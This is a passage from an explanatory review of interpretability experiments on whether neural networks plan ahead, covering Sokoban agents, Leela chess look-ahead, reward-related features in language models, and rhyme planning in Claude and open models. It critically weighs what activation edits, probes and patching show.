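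In the simplified update given earlier, suppose that a and b are both 0.5 and that the board contributes nothing on squares 3 to 5, so that each of these squares takes the average of its two neighbors' activations. Suppose also that "right" starts at 0.6 on all three. (These numbers are made up.) If square 6 also has 0.6, square 5 stays at 0.6. If a wall holds square 6 at −1.5, square 5 becomes

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.45

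At the next update, square 4 drops to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.45) ≈ 0.08. The path disappears one square at a time, starting from the wall.

In their path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. The network extended a path backward from the target, which went straight through a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activation then spread back toward the junction and weakened the path there. The other branch became active and joined the path coming from the box.

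The researchers then changed each negative activation at the squares by the wall to a positive one of the same size. The network kept the blocked path through the wall and failed to find the correct route.

To test this more widely, Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for moments when a planned step's activation fell by more than half right after the activation at a neighboring square turned negative. Making the neighboring activation positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term path channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected a lower rate in the short-term channels, where negative values also help to choose between routes and avoid trapping boxes.

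This edit removes the wall's influence but also adds support for the path, because it makes the neighbor's value positive. In the example above, changing square 6 from −1.5 to 1.5 raises square 5 to 1.05. Changing it to 0 would leave square 5 at 0.3, still a loss of half. The 85.1% may therefore overstate how often the negative value alone caused the loss. It also describes activations, not how often the agent then followed a blocked route.

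### How rival routes compete

A network may also have to choose between two open routes. The Sokoban agent does this through kernels that make directions on the same square suppress each other. This suppression occurs only among the short-term path channels, so the agent can keep plans for later without them interfering with the next push.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that by the end of training, the average connection from a direction to itself is about 0.5, while the average connection to another direction is about −0.2. Let D and R be the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square. Ignoring all other inputs, each update gives

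D_new = 0.5D − 0.2R

R_new = 0.5R − 0.2D

The sum D + R shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size, but the difference D − R shrinks only to 0.7. Relative to the sum, the difference therefore grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 per update. If D starts at 0.52 and R at 0.48, R falls below zero after four updates. (In the real network, input from the board and neighboring squares keeps the winning path from fading as well.)

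Without the −0.2 terms, the ratio of D to R would never change. This matches the kernel ablation described earlier, in which both routes stayed active. In the unedited network, a route with a small initial advantage suppressed the other within the first two moves.

The ablation doesn't show whether the network settles on the better route. That depends on what makes one path's activation stronger than another's.

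Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's hidden state at the start, leaving out the last two squares of each. The network completed both, then kept the longer route and erased the shorter one. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter route.

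The network apparently favors the route that connects to the target first, or the one that connects more strongly if both connect at the same time. This is usually also the shortest route, since paths grow at a limited speed and short ones are finished sooner. The agent therefore tends to take short routes without comparing their lengths. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so the longer route loses at least 0.6 points. The evidence comes from one level with two starting states, but the reversal is what we would expect if the network picks whichever route connects first, and it would be hard to explain if the network chose by counting steps.

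### Does the agent assign a value to each plan?

In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. The Sokoban agent has a separate output, called the critic, that estimates this value for use in training. If the agent also compares plans by value, it might store a value for each plan.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values by training linear probes to predict the critic's estimate. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation in the estimate, depending on the layer, while probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2%. They checked by eye whether the single-square probes gave different values along different plans, and found no such pattern.

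The success of the whole-board probes is weak evidence that the network evaluates its plans. Averaging each activation over the board before training the probe worked almost as well, explaining 95.2 to 99.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe was probably counting the squares that the agent planned to step on, since the number of steps left almost fully determines the value.

But the failure to find a value for each plan is also weak evidence that the network doesn't evaluate plans. The critic outputs one value for the whole situation, so the probes had no labels for the value of rejected plans. The network could also rank plans by something other than the critic's value. Taufeeque and colleagues reported only low confidence in their conclusion that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

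In their path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues argue instead that the path channels themselves resemble a Q-function, which gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation. Targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation, both of which spread back along the path to earlier steps, and the network usually chooses the direction with the higher activation. The main difference from a true Q-function is that the path channels seem to ignore the penalty for each step, as the experiment with the longer route suggests.

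This argument is convincing when the outcome is whether a path reaches a target without being blocked. The path's activation partly reflects this, and the forced-positive edit shows that the network's plan depends on it. There is much less evidence that the agent compares how good two open routes are. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason.

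If the argument is right, it is also harder to test whether a network chooses a step because of how promising it is. If the same activations represent both a step and how promising it is, an experimenter can't change one without changing the other.

### Editing reward signals in language models

Language models can learn from rewards described in their prompts, which gives researchers another way to study predicted outcomes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game with two successive choices. The first choice, left or right, led to a state called Apple or Orange and earned nothing. The second, also left or right, earned a reward. To make the first choice well, the model had to consider what it could earn from the second.

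A standard way to learn this is to update values using the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between what an agent expected and what it now has reason to expect:

δ = r + γ · max Q(next state) − Q(current state, action)

new Q = old Q + α · δ

Here r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards and α is the learning rate. Suppose that "left" has a value of 0, that the best action in the Apple state has a value of 10, that γ = 0.9 and that α = 0.5. Going left gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of "left" rises to 4.5. If something held δ at zero, "left" would keep a value of 0 even though it leads to a reward.

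Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, about two-fifths of the way through Llama, whose activation correlated with this error at 0.58. When they set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned significantly less and its choices fit the learning rule less well. Removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make the fit worse. Setting the error feature to −10 also made later features match the rule's predicted values less closely.

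Similar effects appeared in two other tasks. In a 5-by-5 grid, zeroing four error features made Llama clearly worse at predicting another agent's moves, while removing control features had little effect. The other task had no rewards, and Llama had to predict the next step of a random walk on a 15-node graph. Zeroing one feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

These results suggest that Llama needs the error features to learn which actions are worthwhile. But an error signal measures how the latest outcome differed from expectations, not where a plan is likely to lead. The edits also mostly made performance worse. A stronger test would be to raise the error signal after Llama goes left and check whether it then goes left more often, even when going right earns more reward.

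A correlation between a network's activity and an error signal does not show that the network uses that signal. Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied vectors extracted from language models that carry information about how sentences tend to continue after particular verbs. Editing the information about a verb's usual sentence structure changed which structures the models preferred. The vectors also encoded error signals that could have driven learning from the prompt, but the models' later output did not causally depend on them.

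Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a prediction of success rather than error. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, then gave the name *value neurons* to the 1% of activations in a layer that mattered most to the probe. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing these in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of math problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across layers 2 to 5. Zeroing random activations left it at 74.6%. In layer 2, the edit also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on factual recall.

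This shows that the model needs those activations for reasoning, but not that it uses them to predict success. A model might do badly at math because it can no longer estimate its progress or because it can no longer represent the problem. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that the selected activations may overlap with unusually large ones, and that a probe trained on different answers might select different ones. In layer 3, two control methods that selected activations without using reward also lowered accuracy, by 14 and 27 percentage points.

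### Making one option look better

Instead of removing a signal, an experimenter can strengthen it and check whether the model's preference moves the right way. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, did this with simple games in which two players each choose between two actions. They defined a player's incentive as the difference in average payoff between the actions if the opponent chooses at random. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs ranked from 1 to 4, defecting earns 4 or 2 and cooperating earns 3 or 1, so the incentive to defect is

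(4 + 2)/2 − (3 + 1)/2 = 1

The researchers found a direction in the models' activations that tracked this incentive. They removed the part of it that pointed toward the answer's letter, so that the edit would not directly promote one answer. They then pushed the activations along the remaining direction, leaving the game and prompt unchanged.

Nine of the games tested have one action that is better whatever the opponent does. In both versions of Qwen2.5, the push increased the preference for that action in all nine, while pushes in random directions had almost no effect. The push had no reliable effect in games where the best action depends on the opponent. In Llama, it increased the preference for the better action in only five of the nine games, and random pushes also had some effect.

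This comes close to editing only a predicted outcome, but the effect was modest. It appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to the two actions, while a test of the choices they generated was inconclusive. The models already preferred the better action in these nine games, so the edit could have made them more decisive without changing how they valued the actions. The lack of a reliable effect in other games makes that explanation less likely.

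The two Qwen models also differed in how much they normally relied on the signal. The instruction-tuned version chose the predicted action more often when the signal was stronger, even after Ferraz and colleagues accounted for the payoffs. The base version showed no such relationship, but editing the signal still shifted its preferences. An edit can therefore influence a choice through information that the model hardly uses on its own.

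In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), experimenters steered a model toward positive or negative feeling while it processed the description of one option, then let it choose. When the model wrote the description itself, steering made the text more positive, and the text alone was enough to influence the choice. But steering still had an effect when the text contained no trace of it, so the edit must have worked through the activations that the model had stored while reading. The more positive the steering, the more the model favored that option, and six other models showed similar effects. However, the edit changed how good the option seemed in general, not a prediction about any particular result.

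### Changing the outcome but not the plan

The most informative edit would change only the outcome that a network predicts, not the plan it represents. Right after the edit, a probe should decode the same future moves as before. If the network's choice depends on that prediction, it should then drop a plan that it now predicts will fail, or adopt one that it now predicts will succeed.

The piece-movement experiment in Leela comes closest to this for a plan of several steps. It was designed to leave the representation of the third move intact and hide only what follows from that move. But Jenner and colleagues don't report checking with their probe that the third move was still readable after the edit. They also removed information about the consequences without replacing it, so they could only show that the best move became less likely.

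The knight sacrifice could be used for a further test. In the corrupted position, the rook can still reach h4, but a piece on h6 blocks the checkmate. An experimenter could run Leela on this position and replace only the information the rook heads carry from h4 with activations from the original position. If Leela relies on the predicted checkmate, it should then play the knight sacrifice even though the sacrifice loses. Damage to the network would be unlikely to cause that particular mistake.

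In Sokoban, an experimenter would first have to find a signal that represents a route's outcome separately from the route itself, and the path channels may not contain one. The language-model experiments change how attractive an option is while keeping its description fixed, but the choice is a single step, so there is no represented sequence of future actions to hold constant.

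## Can a network depend on the right plan and still not follow it?

Jenner and colleagues tested look-ahead on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong, although the winning move is its top choice partway through the layers. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

### Reading a move from each layer

The researchers used the *logit lens* to find them, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. The part of the network that scores moves normally receives only the last layer's activations. The logit lens gives it an earlier layer's activations instead, which shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

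In Leela, Sandmann and colleagues do this by zeroing everything the later attention and MLP steps would add. They keep the later rescaling steps, because Leela rescales its activations after each addition and the scoring part takes rescaled activations as input. The network then scores moves from all 64 squares as usual.

The moves this produces are recognizable as chess. In a tournament in which each layer always played its top move, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.) In one puzzle, the early layers favor captures, layer 9 favors a queen check, and the full network chooses the correct knight sacrifice.

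These intermediate choices come from a shortened network that never runs in a real game, so they are not decisions that the full network makes and then reverses. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if the solution ranks first at any one earlier layer, and a crude rule such as "capture something" will sometimes rank it first.

### A checkmate that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The table shows the probability of each of four moves at different layers.

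| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.8% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, when the network can hardly have looked ahead. Other queen captures also score well there, so a general bias toward captures could explain it. At layer 12, which contains L12H12, the head that links the third move to the first, the winning capture rises to 88% and the losing capture on h2 falls to almost zero. The last two layers then shift most of the probability to quiet retreats, although the chess engine Stockfish rates every move except the winning one as clearly losing for Black.

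### Is look-ahead still working?

Leela might get these puzzles wrong because its look-ahead fails. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that were hard for a weak network. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so that the network could finish the winning line after it was started.

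Patching, ablation and probing gave much the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. In 61.6% of puzzles, removing the single weight in L12H12 did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the checkmate example, removing that weight lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

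The causal effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the correct move's low initial probability.

These results show that look-ahead raises the probability of the correct move in the output, but not that it made that move rank first in an earlier layer. For a stricter test, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Removing the one weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. When they also removed the matching weight in a layer 13 head that partly backs up L12H12, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control that removed another heavily used weight in each head.

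The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, since information about future moves can travel by other paths. But the correct move often ranked first by only a small margin at this layer, and in more than half of the puzzles it still ranked first after both cuts. In those puzzles, heuristics that favor checks and captures may have been enough to find it.

Leela's average estimate of its chance of winning was 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the correct move was played, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. The network therefore rates most of these positions as winning one move later, but its final layer does not represent the original position as winning. This is another reason why it is safer to say that Leela represents the winning line, and that this makes the line's first move more likely but not likely enough to be chosen. Saying that Leela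 solved the puzzle and then ignored the solution would be too strong for most cases.

### Does a preference for safe play outweigh the plan?

In the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and most of the forgotten correct moves are checks or captures. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favor safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

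To measure this, they borrowed terms from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose programmers wrote separate scores for things such as king safety and threats. For each legal move, they calculated how much the move would change a score, then averaged these changes using the probabilities that a layer gives to the moves. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to a move that lowers it by 10, the average is

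0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11

On 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it by steering the network. For a given score and layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the full network's average for that score. They averaged this direction over all squares and over the 10,000 positions, which included no puzzles, and scaled it to length 1. They multiplied it by the typical size of the layer's activations and by a chosen strength, and added the result to every square. A negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction, to lower that average.

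The best steering setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a strength of −0.5. Reducing the weight on the player's own king safety or increasing the weight on attacking also helped. Because choosing the best of many settings exaggerates its benefit, the researchers selected the strength on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, measured the result on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Fifty random directions, with strengths selected the same way, did much worse.

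With the edit, Leela solved 519 puzzles in the full set that it had failed without it, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the edit recovers a solution that look-ahead had already computed. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any edit that favors aggressive moves should solve some of them, whether or not the network had computed a plan. The same edit also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover.

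Sandmann and colleagues address part of this objection by measuring how closely each of 31 Stockfish scores tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Scores that track these move types more closely did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety-related scores steered better than this relationship predicts.

They also found that steering at layer 2, using the score for the opponent's king, worked almost as well as steering at layer 13. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this early edit recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the final layer. An edit that made every layer more aggressive should have raised the probability much earlier, so this supports the idea that the edit weakens something the last layer does.

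A more direct test would combine the two kinds of edit, steering Leela away from safe play while also removing the weights that carry information about the third move to the first move's square. If steering works by letting the plan influence the first move, it should recover far fewer puzzles with those weights removed than it does alone.

The Stockfish scores are also only stand-ins for whatever Leela computes. People wrote them, they describe the position after a single move, and the researchers chose which ones to call safety-related. An edit based on the score for threats may change several things inside Leela that don't match any human concept. Sandmann and colleagues do not identify the mechanism that favors safe moves, although they trace much of its effect to the last layer's MLP. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but ran the causal experiments on only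 one.

### Did training ask for these moves?

Leela's policy network is trained to predict the share of a search's visits that each move receives, not to solve puzzles. If the search rarely visited these sacrifices, giving them a low probability would be correct for the task the network was trained on.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle, with the original settings. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the probabilities read from layer 13 were closer than the network's actual output to the distribution of visits, which the network is trained to match. Training would therefore have rewarded the right answer if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

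The last layer isn't generally harmful, though. On puzzles that Leela solves, layer 13 is closer to the target in only 7.3% of cases, and removing the last layer lowers the network's tournament rating by about 600 points. The preference for safe play seems to be a good rule that the network applies too widely.

In actual games, search corrects most of these errors. When the engine could examine only one position, it played the network's top move and so failed every forgotten puzzle. It found the correct move in 53.7% of these puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

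### Influencing a choice and determining it

The forgotten puzzles matter for plan editing because they show the difference between influencing an action and determining it, which is easy to miss. A plan *influences* an action if changing the plan changes the action's probability, and *determines* it, in a given situation, if changing the plan changes which action the network takes.

Suppose a network has to choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move that would otherwise be equally likely. In this made-up example, look-ahead adds 2 to the sacrifice's logit and a preference for safety subtracts 3. The sacrifice's logit ends up 1 below the quiet move's, giving it a probability of about 27%. If an experimenter removes the look-ahead, the gap grows to 3 and the probability drops to about 5%. The network plays the quiet move in both cases, even though the edit reduces the sacrifice's log-odds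 by 2, slightly more than the average effect of patching the third move's square in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles.

A large log-odds reduction is therefore evidence only that the plan influences the action. To show that a plan determines an action, experimenters need to report how often the edit changes the network's top choice. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban by counting the levels in which the agent took the other route. Even then, the result holds only for the situations they tested. The agent might not follow the same plan in a level where the planned route conflicted with a strong habit.

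A network that takes a wrong action may still have computed a plan. In most forgotten puzzles, patching and probing both detect the winning line inside Leela, even though that line isn't evident from its move.

This also affects how we should interpret failed edits. If a network's behavior stays the same after an experimenter writes in a new plan, the network may not use that information, or it may use it but give more weight to something else. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent often didn't follow edits that would have trapped a box, and we can't determine which explanation is right from a success rate. The agent's move probabilities could help. If the edit made the intended push more likely without making it the top choice, the plan had some influence. Where a method like the logit lens works, an experimenter could also check whether the push became the top choice at an intermediate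 stage and then lost its place, as the queen's capture on f1 did.

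## Can a language model's planned rhyme be removed or replaced?

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. It could *improvise*, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that fits. Or it could *plan*, representing a possible last word before it starts the line and writing toward that word. Improvisation might seem more likely because models produce one token at a time.

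Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested the two hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model, taking the most likely token at each step, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

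### From the last word back to the line break

To find out where "rabbit" came from, Lindsey and colleagues made an *attribution graph*, a map of how the features active on one prompt contribute to one output token. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. It works like the transcoders described earlier, except that a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer.
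2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active on each token. They held the model's attention patterns fixed and added a correction wherever the transcoder's output differed from that of the real MLPs.
3. Starting from the output "rabbit", they traced which features contributed to it, then which features contributed to those, and dropped the ones that mattered little.
4. They grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand.

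In the graph, features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyme sound. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, a separate token before the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then contributed to features on the last token before the rhyme that promote writing "rabbit". If the model had improvised, the features for rhyme and for meaning should have come together only at the end of the second line.

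The "rabbit" features seem to be ordinary features that also activate when the model reads about rabbits. The word "carrot" might activate them by association, so finding them active at the line break doesn't prove that the model uses them to choose an ending. The graph also describes the substitute model, not Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treated the graph as a source of hypotheses, which they tested by editing Claude after labeling and grouping the features.

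### Suppressing and injecting words

Most of the edits suppressed features on the line break by setting them to −10 times their normal activation, which changes what they add to the output eleven times as much as setting them to zero would. The edit therefore removes the features' push toward the planned word and adds a push against it. As a result, a fall in that word's probability is weaker evidence that the model needed the features than the same fall after zeroing.

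To measure the effects, Lindsey and colleagues kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and recorded the probabilities of different endings. They also had the model write the whole second line 500 times for each edit. The table lists the most common endings.

| Edit at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
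| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

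When every word of the line but the last is fixed, suppressing "rabbit" makes "habit" almost certain, although "a starving habit" makes little sense. The model apparently had "habit" available as a second candidate. But when the model writes the whole line, suppressing "rabbit" reduces the share of "habit" from 34% to 26%, and more lines end in "it" (such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it"). The change from "rabbit" to "habit" therefore depends on how much of the line the experimenters have fixed.

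Suppressing the rhyme sound reduced the activations of both planned words to less than 10% of normal, as we would expect if the sound features activate the candidates. The model then chose other animals that could be starving, so the edit removed the rhyme but left the meaning largely intact. In the freely written lines, "blabber" and "grabber" still contain the "ab" sound from "grab it". This fits the graph, which contained separate features promoting words with that sound.

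The strongest evidence comes from injecting "green", after which 73% of lines ended in that word. Damage to the model might make "rabbit" less likely, but it would hardly make one particular unrelated word so common. Lines ended in "green" even when it broke the rhyme, as in "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". But the edit also seems to make the word more likely in general. In the four sample lines that end in "sheen" or "red", "green" appears earlier, as in "delighted with the green leafy sheen".

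Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the unedited model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so they may have scored some cases by meaning, not exact word.

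This test shows that injecting a word is often enough to set the ending, but not that the model normally plans the ending. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder lacks features for some planned words, or the model doesn't always plan. If the 25 poems were typical, some of the successful injections were probably in poems where the researchers would have found no plan to replace.

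### Writing toward the planned word

If the model improvises, suppressing "rabbit" should change only the last word. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features on the line break also appeared in this graph, where they contributed to comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

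The researchers then gave the model the second line up to "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit". Instead of "like a starving rabbit", the model wrote "a powerful habit". The edit removed the comparison as well as the animal, and the new words lead naturally to "habit". This is hard to explain if the model chooses a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, because the wording changed three words before the original rhyme.

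This is evidence of backward planning, but it comes from one continuation of one line. Hanna and Ameisen measured the effect over many couplets in open models and found that the words before an edited rhyme did not necessarily fit the new rhyme any better.

### Why the position of the edit matters

Changing a line's ending with an edit does not by itself show that the model planned the ending. Editing the activations just before the last word could raise the score of "green" directly and produce the same ending in a model that improvises. Jacopin (2026) makes this point about the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?* and argues that the important evidence is where the edit works.

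Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another, each time measuring the probability that the line would end in "green". The edit affected this probability only when they applied it at the line break.

An edit at the line break can directly affect only the model's next token, which is the first word of the second line. It can affect the last word only indirectly, either through later tokens attending back to the line break or by changing the words in between. In the fixed-line tests, those words don't change, so the effect must come through attention. If the edit merely promoted "green" as the next word, the second lines would start with "green", but the published samples start with words such as "evaded", "freeing" and "upon".

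The "green" feature comes from another poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" does here, and it is active on the word "green" in many contexts. It seems to represent the word without directly causing the model to write it, which would explain why the edit fails next to the last word. The edit works on the line break because other parts of the model use what is stored there to choose the ending.

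The line break might also stand out for a less interesting reason. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so the edit can remove the original plan only at that position. At any other token, the injected "green" has to compete with an intact "rabbit". A better-controlled sweep would suppress both words on the line break in every run and vary only where "green" is injected. If "green" still worked only when injected on the line break, the position itself would have to matter.

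The sweep used one poem and injected one hand-picked feature. Lindsey and colleagues don't give the injection strength, although they report strengths of 5 to 15 times a reference activation for their other edits. As with the Sokoban edits, an effect at other positions might appear only at a different strength. Jacopin tested much smaller open models at several strengths and found the effect at the end of the prompt instead of on the line break.

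Because the attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the later token attends to the line break. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of their measurements inside the model are also less independent of the graph than they look, because their editing method blocks indirect effects up to a chosen layer. Changes in other features up to that layer are therefore guaranteed to match the graph's direct effects. The researchers regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence because this problem doesn't affect them.

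### Two candidates, but is there a comparison?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model considers several alternatives and that this is a signature of planning. The edits support the first claim. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the line begins, and when the line is held fixed through "starving", suppressing one feature makes the model choose the other word.

The 500 unedited samples suggest that the model has not yet chosen the next line's last word at the line break. Later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones, so the line break has essentially the same activations in every sample. Yet 34% of the lines end in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". The activations on the line break make some endings much more likely than others, but the final choice also depends on the words the model samples as it writes.

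As with Leela's two lines of play, having two candidates doesn't show that the model compares them. The rhyme features could activate every suitable word they are connected to, and the line could then end in whichever word best fits its opening, without any step that predicts how good each finished line would be. Suppressing "rabbit" left "habit" at 98% of its normal activation, so there is no sign that the two compete on the line break as rival routes do in the Sokoban agent. This is only weak evidence against a comparison, because the editing method blocks some indirect effects and a comparison could happen later in the line. No edit in the study targets a prediction of how well a candidate would work.

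### The same couplet in a newer Claude model

Anthropic researchers returned to the couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), with a method that doesn't use transcoders. They trained two language models together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

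In Claude Opus 4.6, the description of the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into vectors, and took the difference Δ. They then added this difference to the activations h on the line break only:

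h′ = h + α · ||h|| · Δ / ||Δ||

The factor α sets the size of the push relative to the activations. When α was 0.5 or more, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The researchers say the steering worked only about half the time. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because the text partly broke down. One completion was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, so it may have changed the line's topic as well as its planned ending. Because the researchers steered only on the line break, the result doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 depends on that token more than on others.

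The researchers also tried patching, replacing the activations on the line break with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. In Opus 4.6, this had no effect on the ending. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt vector may be too inaccurate. Steering may have succeeded where patching failed because the researchers could change the activations by as much as they liked.

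In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same patch consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. Their original result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder or of extreme steering strengths, at least for this couplet.

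## Do other language models hold a rhyme plan at the line break?

Researchers outside Anthropic can't edit Claude's activations, because its weights aren't public. They have run similar experiments on open models, and in most of these models they found no working rhyme plan at the line break.

### One model out of fourteen

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families: Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion) and Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion). They had the models complete couplets and trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, but a probe on the line break in a couplet did far better.

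In Gemma-3, the probe on the line break did better than one on the next token, the first word of the second line, and its advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In the other two families, it had no clear advantage in the small models but a clear one in the largest.

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched between prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. One prompt began "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner ended the line with "fear". Both prompts continued with "and hoped that", so a patch couldn't work by changing how the second line began. The table shows how often the second line took the partner's rhyme when they patched one token at every layer.

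| Model | Patch on the last word | Patch on the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, the line-break patch never exceeded 7%.

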